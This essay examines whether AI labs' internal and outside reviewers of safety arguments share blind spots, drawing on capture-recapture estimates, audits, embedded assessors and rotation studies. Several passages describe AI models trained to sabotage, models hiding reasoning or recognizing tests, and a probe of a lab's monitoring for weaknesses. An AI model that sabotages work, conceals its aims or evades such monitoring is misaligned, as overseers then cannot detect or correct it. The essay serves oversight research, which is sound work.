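In the earlier example of 100 faults, ten of which a lab's reviewers all find hard to spot, each reviewer finds 82. Two like-minded reviewers find 91 faults between them, 73 of which both find. The formula gives an estimated total of about 92 (82 × 82 / 73), which would leave one fault unfound, when there are actually nine.

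| Second reviewer | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated faults left | Actual faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 73 | 91 | 1.1 | 9 |
| With independent errors | 67.2 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| With different hard faults | 66.6 | 97.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The like-minded pair leave the most faults undiscovered, but they produce the lowest estimate of how many remain. Adding a third like-minded reviewer makes this worse. If the lab treats the first two as a single reviewer and compares their combined findings with the third's, it estimates that about 0.2 faults remain, when the true number is 7.4.

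No one can detect the mistake from the pair's own results. If two reviewers each find 82 faults, 73 of them in common, they might be working independently on a document with 92 faults, in which case their agreement is justified, or they might share a blind spot on a document with 100.

A reviewer with a different background could settle the question. The overlap between the pair's findings predicts that about one fault remains. If the document has 100 faults, a third like-minded reviewer would find only one or two more, which would seem to confirm the prediction. An equally skilled reviewer who finds different faults hard to spot would find about eight more. If a newcomer finds many more faults than predicted, that is good evidence that the earlier reviewers shared a blind spot. If someone from a very different background also finds almost nothing, the lab has better reason to believe the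 earlier reviewers were right.

Applying this to real safety arguments would be difficult. An objection doesn't always identify a real fault, and Bowman and colleagues disagreed with some of the concerns their reviewers raised. Two reviewers may also describe the same weakness so differently that it's hard to tell whether they found the same one. Objections vary in importance too, so a count isn't very meaningful if it gives a miscounted survey answer the same weight as an unsupported central premise.

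The reviewers would also have to work on the same fixed draft and submit their findings before reading each other's. The 2025 reviews of Anthropic's pilot report met neither condition. Barrett and colleagues came closer, since all six read DeepMind's safety case separately and noted their concerns before working together. They recommend this order to avoid groupthink, and it also leaves a record of who found what. A lab that kept these records for every review could learn which of its reviewers tend to find the same things, even if it never trusted the estimated totals.

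### Planting faults on purpose

A lab can also test reviewers by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find nine out of ten, the lab might assume that they also find about 90% of real faults. This method avoids one difficulty with capture-recapture, because the people who planted the faults know the correct answers.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test of this kind at Anthropic. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it from an audit. They added two harmless models for comparison. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to work out which models were which. He had the results of an automated auditing agent that had generated about 2,100 test conversations.

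Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each harmless model a below 50% chance of being a saboteur. The automated agent would have done much worse alone, because its overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarized and averaged across thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

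The result shows that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that makes no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledged that this is much easier than the cases that worry safety researchers most. They suggested future tests with models whose sabotage looks like honest error, models that conceal their aims, and models that recognize an audit. METR had made a similar criticism of earlier planted-fault tests in its 2025 review. It was not surprised that auditors had caught behavior so broad and easy to trigger, and it thought the tests provided little evidence about rarer or subtler problems.

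The design also removed much of the effect of the auditor's priors. Bowman did not know which models were saboteurs, but he knew he was looking for them. In a normal audit, a reviewer might start with a 1% estimate of the chance of sabotage. A clue as strong as the one in the earlier example would raise that estimate to only 9%, but it would raise a 50% estimate to 91%. The test therefore measured whether an auditor can find sabotage when expecting it, while a shared prior does most harm when nobody expects the fault. A lab could make the test more realistic by occasionally including a saboteur in routine audits without telling the auditors when.

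Even then, the results would depend on which faults the planters think of. Bowman is a co-author of the study, and his colleagues shared many of his ideas about how a model might misbehave. In the 100-fault example, if colleagues planted 20 faults, all of kinds that people at the lab easily spot, two like-minded reviewers would find nearly all of them, and the lab would conclude that less than one real fault remained. But nine would remain, as before, because the planted faults would not include the kinds that people at the lab don't think about.

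Outsiders could choose the faults instead, but they might include too many of the kind the lab finds hard to spot. If half of their 20 faults were of that kind, the pair would find only about 12, and the lab would estimate that the document contained more than 150 faults when the true number is 100. Planted faults are a poor way to estimate a total unless they have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones, which nobody knows in advance. They are better at showing which kinds of fault reviewers miss, so a lab would learn more from separate results for each kind than from an overall percentage.

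Planting faults in written safety arguments would test internal reviewers more directly than planting them in models. Someone could alter a draft risk report so that it counts a missing survey answer as a "no", or remove a group of users from the description of who has access to a model. Both examples are based on mistakes Anthropic made. Using past mistakes also means colleagues don't have to imagine a fault they would normally overlook. The main drawback is that someone has to keep a reliable list of the planted faults and remove them all before executives use the report to make a decision.

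### Internal testers against bug bounty participants

Jailbreaks are easier to count than flaws in a safety argument, so they allow a direct comparison between insiders and outsiders. According to Anthropic's August 2026 report, as thezvi quotes it, the company has met its goal of outperforming all the public participants in its bug bounty programs combined. The report lists this goal among several protections Anthropic planned to have before its models could greatly accelerate AI research.

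Whether Anthropic still needs the participants depends on how much their findings overlap with the internal testers', which the totals alone don't show. Suppose the internal testers find 60 jailbreaks and the participants find 40. If all 40 are among the 60, the company could do without the participants. If only ten are, it would miss 30 jailbreaks without them.

An internal team that beats one group of outsiders may still do worse than another. thezvi concluded from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The internal program may have overtaken the institute since then, but the company's goal was only for it to beat the bug bounty participants.

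A smaller exercise in the same report tested the systems Anthropic uses to detect misbehavior by Claude inside the company. A METR employee tried to get around this monitoring and found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, though none was as serious as those it already knew about. To estimate how many weaknesses remained, Anthropic would also need to know how many of its own earlier findings the METR employee could rediscover without help.

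## Whether the outside field is more varied than the lab

The fourth premise of the argument against relying on internal review is that outsiders think in more varied ways than lab staff. METR and the engineers who reviewed DeepMind's safety case found weaknesses in arguments that had already passed a lab's own checks. They may have found these weaknesses because they think differently from lab staff, or only because more people were looking. The premise may also be true of some outsiders and false of others, since they include both evaluators who used to work at the labs and engineers who have never met anyone from one.

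### Why varied critics should find more

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions. In the earlier example, a thousand test tasks without sabotage were good evidence only on the assumption that the model couldn't tell a test from real work. Researchers who all hold the same assumption may not notice they are relying on it, so criticism of it has to come from someone who doesn't hold it.

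Longino set four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs recognized places to publish it, and its members have to change their beliefs when it is sound. Critics and defenders have to share some standards, or they can't agree on what counts as a good objection. They also need roughly equal intellectual authority, so that no view wins just because powerful people hold it.

METR's reviews of Anthropic partly meet these conditions. METR published its criticism and Anthropic revised its reports, but Anthropic also decided what the public could read and what to do with the model. The condition about shared standards limits how different a useful critic can be, because someone who sees no point in testing models for hidden aims will struggle to persuade people whose job is to run those tests.

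Lu Hong and Scott Page argued mathematically for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, problem solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each solver had three step sizes. One with steps of 2, 7 and 11 would look that many places ahead, move to any higher number, and stop when none of the three was higher. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6 on average, and groups of ten random solvers 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

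Hong and Page also proved a general theorem. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that for every answer short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. If the pool is large enough, a random group of some size will then outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individual solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion. A large random group is almost certain to include someone who can make each improvement, while the top performers in a large enough pool are all copies of one solver. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) changed the simulation so that skill at one problem carried over to similar ones, and groups of the best performers then often outperformed random ones.

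The theorem therefore shows that variety can beat skill, but not that it usually does. It also assumes that everyone agrees which answer is better, but a lab and its critics may disagree about whether an objection is sound. If everyone in the pool learned the same methods, choosing reviewers at random would add little variety.

Critics who start out with different views may also come to think alike by talking to each other. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, and learns from their own results and their contacts' results. If everyone hears from everyone, a few unlucky early results can persuade them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake. Communities with fewer links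 took longer to agree but were more often right.

Zollman later gave stomach ulcers as a real example. After a 1954 study of more than 1,000 biopsies found no bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely gave up on the bacterial hypothesis until the 1980s, when bacteria turned out to cause most ulcers.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that having fewer links between researchers helps only when a problem is hard, for instance when there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the methods. On easier problems, more communication is better. Checking whether a model hides its aims seems hard, since few groups can do it and the signs may be faint. If those groups read the same forums and attend the same workshops, an early result could mislead all of them.

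### How close the evaluators are to the labs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Many members have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much AI safety work. The researchers concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one community, whose recruiting and research reinforced each other. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations. People can therefore move from a lab to an evaluator and remain in the community where they learned what to worry about.

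This kind of study can describe a shared culture but can't measure how often its members make the same mistakes. The members disagree about many things, including whether anyone should be building frontier AI.

Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as bias and unfair treatment, mostly work separately from AI safety researchers. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. The 80% figure is less striking if the communities differ greatly in size, since random pairing would keep 68% of collaborations within a community if one were four times as large as the other. But so few papers connect the two that an assumption common among safety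 researchers could easily go unchallenged by people who don't share it.

People also move between the labs, the outside evaluators and government. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano ran a team there, then founded the research center that METR grew out of, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at its British counterpart, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

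Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced similar links among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a charity associated with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman objected mainly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that others had attacked some evaluators over their ties to effective altruism.

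Shared funders are a reason to suspect a conflict of interest, but only indirect evidence of shared priors. Career moves are better evidence, because people learn what to check from the places they work. A former employee may also know where a company's records are weak, which would take a stranger months to find out.

METR's reviews show that people with these ties can find real faults and publish them. But METR's main objections to the 2025 pilot report were that a model might hide its reasoning or recognize a test, and safety researchers had discussed both worries for years. We can't judge from those reviews how well METR would detect a fault that hardly anyone in the community has thought of.

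### What the rules for choosing reviewers leave out

Anthropic has written rules for choosing the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers, and everyone above them in the organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and the people above them also may not live with, be related to, or be romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic looks for reviewers with reasons to be candid, and says it should avoid teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their success. It consults its board about the choice, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve it.

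These rules cover money and close personal ties, but not similar training, shared mentors or similar beliefs about what can go wrong. A reviewer who was trained by the person who wrote the report, and who agrees with that person about every important danger, could still qualify.

The rules may even make reviewers more alike. Anthropic wants people with significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, especially people who know how such tests can mislead. The requirement is sensible, since a reviewer who had never heard of models faking good behavior would miss a lot. But most people with that experience got it at the labs, the evaluators or the programs that supply staff to both.

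The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, has similar gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, but not jobs they recently left or may soon take. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, one member of its team was discussing a job with the company. The team could still answer no to the question about simultaneous employment, although METR disclosed the talks separately. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show his move from OpenAI.

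Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission. A similar rule for AI evaluators would target conflicts of interest, but it would also show where reviewers had learned to think about AI risk. A company could then see whether all its outside reviewers had come from the same two labs.

The contract matters as well as the choice of reviewer. METR did its 2025 pilot review under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, though it thought the redactions in the report itself struck a reasonable balance. The published review contains significant disagreements, so Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to remove all criticism. But a reviewer who needs permission to publish may, without readers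 knowing, leave out an objection that seems likely to cause trouble.

Under its current policy, Anthropic lets reviewers in a full outside review publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them. This removes a reason to stay silent, but it won't make reviewers notice assumptions they share with the company.

### Assessors on site at OpenAI

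OpenAI has given similar reasons for inviting outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots". On November 16, 2026, the company went further, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would work with its internal systems:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
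| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward |
| Transluce | How well the company's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The arrangement gives outsiders evidence they could not get before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with staff. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

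OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

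Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavorable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wanted time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a weak argument, which outsiders could start checking immediately.

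Evaluators who work inside a lab get better access but may become less independent. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to work inside OpenAI for four months. It also describes earlier joint work, including stress tests of the training OpenAI uses to prevent scheming. Apollo knows these methods well but may have got used to the assumptions behind them. The research on auditors who identify with a client is another reason for caution, though nobody has tested whether a few months on site makes AI evaluators identify with the lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks, which gives evaluators less time to become attached to the company but also less time to learn how it works.

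OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods can stop assessors from going straight to a job at the company, but they can't stop them from gradually adopting the staff's view of which problems are realistic. Before meeting the staff, assessors could write down what they expect to find and which assumptions they doubt. They could then talk more freely with the staff and check later whether their doubts had been answered or forgotten.

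Proposals for embedding evaluators in AI companies could either reduce or increase the variety of outside views. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months, because risks depend on internal practices that keep changing. Continuous access would also mean continuous contact with the same colleagues. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to bring in several organizations with differing viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree.

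OpenAI has mostly given the four outside organizations different jobs, so on many questions it will get only one outside opinion. To benefit from differing viewpoints, the company would need at least two of them to examine the same evidence separately.

Goodfire's position is the least like an independent reviewer's. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Bak-Coleman reports that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, but that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. An investment by a rival might make Goodfire less inclined to please OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether Goodfire's and OpenAI's researchers share the same priors.

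### Trading access for different assumptions

Critics from further away are more likely to have different assumptions, but they usually see less evidence. In the earlier example of a document with 100 faults, suppose a second reviewer with different blind spots joins a typical internal reviewer, but the company redacts part of the document, so the newcomer can't find any of the faults there.

| Second reviewer | Share of the faults they could find out about | Faults that both miss |
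|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 100% | 9 |
| With different blind spots | 100% | 2.6 |
| With different blind spots | 75% | 6.5 |
| With different blind spots | 50% | 10.3 |
| With different blind spots | 25% | 14.2 |

The different reviewer is the better addition only if the visible part contains more than about 58% of the faults. That threshold assumes that hard and easy faults are spread evenly through the document. If the company redacts the passages where its reasoning is weakest, even a small redaction could hide a large share of the faults.

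Academics in other parts of computer science are an obvious source of different assumptions. But the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that their skepticism about AI improving itself may come from inattention, so they might dismiss a danger that a lab employee would investigate.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that most AI research tries to show what a system can do and measures its average performance, while safety engineering tries to show that certain failures won't happen, even in the worst case. In commercial aviation, designers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. If a model passed 99.9% of its tests, an engineer with that background might start by examining the 0.1% it failed.

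Navaie doesn't propose the aviation figure as a target for AI, because there are no comparable failure statistics and the systems keep changing. Safety engineers have little experience of a component that behaves well because it has recognized that it is being tested. Their habits would help them examine a company's procedures and the worst cases, but they might need an AI researcher to tell them that a good test result could be misleading.

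Navaie also examined ten alignment papers for signs of outside checking. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence that nobody checks such work, because Navaie read the papers alone, the sample is tiny, and a paper can't cite a replication that comes out after it. A larger study in progress uses at least 30 papers and a second reader, but counting later attempts to repeat the results would be a better test. If such attempts are rare, the open field supplies less organized skepticism than you would expect from its size.

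Social scientists can notice problems in the institutions that do the checking. Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behavior, compared the AEF-1 standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine. He found that virtually all of the standard's 39 references were about AI, and about a third were to work by the people behind the standard. He saw no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest, an omission one would expect from people who mostly read each other.

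He has strong assumptions of his own, though. In the first of his two posts, he described predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". Someone who thinks this may be good at spotting that an evaluator is discussing a job with the company, but would have little reason to spend months looking for a model that hides its aims. He and METR probably miss quite different things, so the two are more useful together than either alone.

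### The Nimrod's independent adviser

A reviewer from another company and discipline can still accept the client's assumption that a system is safe. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the background to the accident for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The likely cause was fuel reaching a hot air duct, a danger built into the design decades earlier.

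A safety case completed the year before the accident should have identified that danger. BAE Systems wrote it for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The work became largely a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ supported the approval without reading BAE's reports.

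QinetiQ's staff worked for neither the ministry nor the authors' employer, but the company had grown out of the ministry's own research agency only a few years earlier, and the ministry was still a major customer. Like an AI evaluator with many former lab employees, QinetiQ was formally independent but shared a background with its client.

The case doesn't prove that shared priors caused the failure. An adviser who doesn't read the reports will miss faults whatever it believes, and QinetiQ may have been careless, unsure of its role or anxious to keep a customer. But the causes are hard to separate, because people who already think an aircraft is safe have less reason to read the documents closely. The 30 years of flying, like a model's record of passing tests, are real evidence of safety, but such a record can also lead everyone involved to think a rare fault isn't worth looking for.

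Haddon-Cave did what the adviser had not. He had no part in the original work, he came from another profession, and the government gave him access to the people and documents. He also knew that an aircraft had been lost, which made the danger much easier to take seriously. An outside reviewer of an AI system would have to be equally suspicious before anything had gone wrong.

### Finding enough auditors

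Demand for outside reviewers is about to grow. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as part of keeping these commitments.

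Placing a permanent team the size of Apollo's at each of the six companies would take 36 people in total. That isn't many, but they would have to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them. The quickest way to find such auditors is to hire from the labs, the existing evaluators and training programs such as MATS. The number of auditors could then rise quickly without much change in the range of their assumptions.

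Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend expanding the supply of auditors rapidly without lowering standards. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. These aims conflict in the short term, because making former lab employees wait reduces the number of auditors with recent experience. A longer wait would make room for people from other fields, but only if auditing firms were willing to train them.

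Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation program, which would help companies avoid incompetent auditors but could teach all auditors to overlook the same things if they had to pass the same course. Their suggestion that auditing organizations form consortia would do more for variety. A consortium could pair an AI evaluator who knows how models behave in tests with an engineer who has investigated accidents in another industry, and give both the same access.

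A company would still have to want such a team. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. Even a company that isn't looking for an easy auditor may prefer one who already understands its approach, because the work will go faster and the objections will seem more sensible. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, but someone other than the company might have to choose the auditors to get more varied ones.

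## Rotating reviewers and hiring from outside the pool

Varied outside auditors are still hard to find, but a lab can try to vary its internal reviewers. It can rotate them so that nobody judges the same team for long, or hire people from other fields where they learned to look for faults. Rotation mainly loosens a reviewer's ties to a particular team. An outside hire may bring different priors and, at first, little attachment to the company.

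| Change | Ties to the team under review | Employer identity | Shared priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a reviewer to another team | Weaker | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Move a builder into review | Strong if the builder reviews former colleagues | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Give the job to another group of employees | Weaker | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Hire from a rival lab | Few at first | Weak at first | Slightly more varied |
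| Hire from another field | Few at first | Weak at first | More varied |

### What rotation changes

A reviewer who has worked with the same team for years may trust its explanations more than a colleague from elsewhere in the company would. In the earlier example of an odd test result, reviewers investigated any fault they considered more than 25% likely. Suppose the team's regular reviewer thinks the result is twice as likely with a hidden fault in the model as without one, and a reviewer who has just moved from another team thinks it is four times as likely. If both started with a 10% estimate of a fault, the regular reviewer ends at 18% and the new one at 31%, so only the new one investigates. If both started at 1%, they end at 2% and 4%, so neither investigates and rotation makes no difference.

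Rotation is better at catching individual slips than faults that like-minded reviewers tend to miss. In the example of 100 faults, a typical reviewer misses nine hard faults and nine easier ones. If a like-minded colleague then checks the same argument, about eight of the hard faults will remain, but only about one of the easier ones.

A lab can also move people who build models into review for a while. They know which records to ask for and which checks their colleagues skip before a deadline. But they still hold the builders' beliefs about what can go wrong, and if they expect to return to their old team, they have a personal reason not to annoy it. A rule against reviewing former colleagues would reduce that pressure but would not change their beliefs.

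Replacing the whole reviewing body is a bigger step, and it can change more than who does the reviewing. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly about to leave, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to replace the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

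A reorganization could replace every reviewer without changing where the company finds them. It could also make the new reviewers less independent if they report to someone whose main job is to get research done.

### Audit partners who have to leave

Accounting offers a large-scale test of rotation within an organization. Under US rules, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. The audit firm usually keeps the client, so the successor has the same employer and probably similar training. This resembles one lab reviewer taking over from another, except that neither partner works for the company they are checking.

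In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's accounts, and found better audits in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of partner. A fresh perspective can't explain the earlier improvement, but partners may work more carefully when they know a successor will soon go through their files. A lab could get some of this benefit just by telling reviewers that a colleague will later check the same argument.

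The US evidence is less encouraging. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. The sample covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest US audit firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

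A small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect. According to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), the tests could have detected a yearly change in accruals (the part of reported profit that doesn't correspond to cash) equal to just 0.07% of a company's assets. However, companies were more likely to announce corrections to their past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived. We would expect this if new partners found old mistakes, but the other measures showed nothing similar.

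*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that financial reports were worse in a new partner's first two years than in the previous partner's last two.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. An auditor's correction is more direct evidence of a good audit than a company's accruals are. Gipper and colleagues also suggest that five years may be short enough, and US oversight strict enough, to stop audits from deteriorating, which would leave little for rotation to improve. Internal reviewers at AI labs don't face inspections like those by the US audit regulator, so rotation might help them more, but these studies can't confirm that.

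Gipper and colleagues also examined 431 cases in which a company changed its audit firm, which is more like replacing the reviewing body. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the company's financial controls, and the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. New firms may have noticed more problems while making more mistakes, though companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors.

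Some partners left before their five years were up, without an obvious reason such as retirement. In the year before these departures, clients were more likely to correct their accounts and inspectors to criticize the audit. Audit firms apparently moved some partners because their work was poor. A manager at an AI lab could use the same kind of unscheduled move to get rid of a reviewer who objects too often, so a fixed timetable would also protect good reviewers.

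In many countries, audit partners can return to a client after a cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favorably. The old partner was also more likely to return if the client had faced larger corrections shortly before the cooling-off period ended. An AI lab with only a few qualified reviewers would soon have to send them back to teams they had already reviewed. The lab should at least not let a team request its old reviewer.

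### Inspectors who come back

Factory inspections give clearer evidence that familiarity matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

Factories fix some problems after each audit, but the researchers controlled for the number of earlier audits. Factories didn't choose lenient auditors, because the auditing company assigned its staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. The study can't show how many violations the auditors missed, since nobody knew the true number. A returning auditor might overlook a violation, or notice it and decide it isn't worth reporting.

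The effect of a returning auditor was about half as large as that of a conflict of interest. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid. Each extra course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses roughly made up for a returning auditor. A lab that replaces an experienced reviewer with an untrained one could easily lose more than it gains. Even so, a later summary from Harvard Business School lists auditors who are new to the factory among the features of the most precise audits.

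Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, had a better measure of what inspectors missed. They compared seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection results at medical device plants with later product recalls. An inspector's findings predicted recalls well on the first visit to a plant but much less well on repeat visits, as Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Ball thought the inspectors might have become complacent.

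Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall was 21% higher when the same inspector came a second time and 57% higher after a third visit. The 57% figure is based on much less data. Of the 4,767 inspections that Ball and colleagues counted, 1,285 were an inspector's second visit to the plant and only 285 were third or later visits. Plants that kept seeing the same inspector may also have differed from others in ways that made recalls more likely.

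In the inspections, the difference appeared by the second visit, which suggests rotating reviewers much sooner than the five years allowed to audit partners. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, so one of its reviewers could reach a second review in six months. But factory auditors and FDA inspectors don't work for the companies they inspect. These studies show what happens when a reviewer gets to know a particular site, but not how much bias remains when a new reviewer still works for the company under review.

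### What a new reviewer doesn't know

A new reviewer may miss faults that the old one would have caught, because the newcomer doesn't know how the system works or what went wrong last time. Whether rotation is still worthwhile depends partly on how much of the safety argument has changed.

Suppose last year's report had 100 faults, and the team has fixed all but the 18 that the reviewer missed. This year's additions contain 50 new faults, five of them hard for the lab's staff to spot. Last year's reviewer would miss all 18 old faults again. A reviewer who knows the system misses 10% of the faults that someone with their background finds easy to spot, while a newcomer might miss 30%.

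| Reviewer of this year's report | Old faults missed | New faults missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's reviewer | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Like-minded successor who knows the system | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Like-minded successor who misses 30% of easy faults | 10.8 | 18 | 28.8 |
| Newcomer from another pool who misses 30% of easy faults | 6 | 18 | 24 |

In this example, replacing last year's reviewer with a like-minded colleague helps only if the colleague misses fewer than about 27% of the easy faults. If the additions contained 100 new faults instead of 50, the limit would fall to 19%. Rotation therefore works best when much of an argument carries over from one report to the next. A newcomer with different blind spots can know less and still do better than last year's reviewer, missing up to 35% of the easy faults in the original example. The comparison makes the pessimistic assumption that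 last year's reviewer never notices an old mistake on a second reading.

When audit firms rotate partners, they make up for the lost knowledge by spending more time on the audit. Gipper and colleagues found that new partners spent noticeably more hours on a client in their first year, and that total audit hours fell as the partner's tenure increased. For large clients, the next partner seemed to "shadow" the current one before taking over, and then needed little extra time in the first year. A lab that gave new reviewers the same deadline as experienced ones would not be allowing for this extra time.

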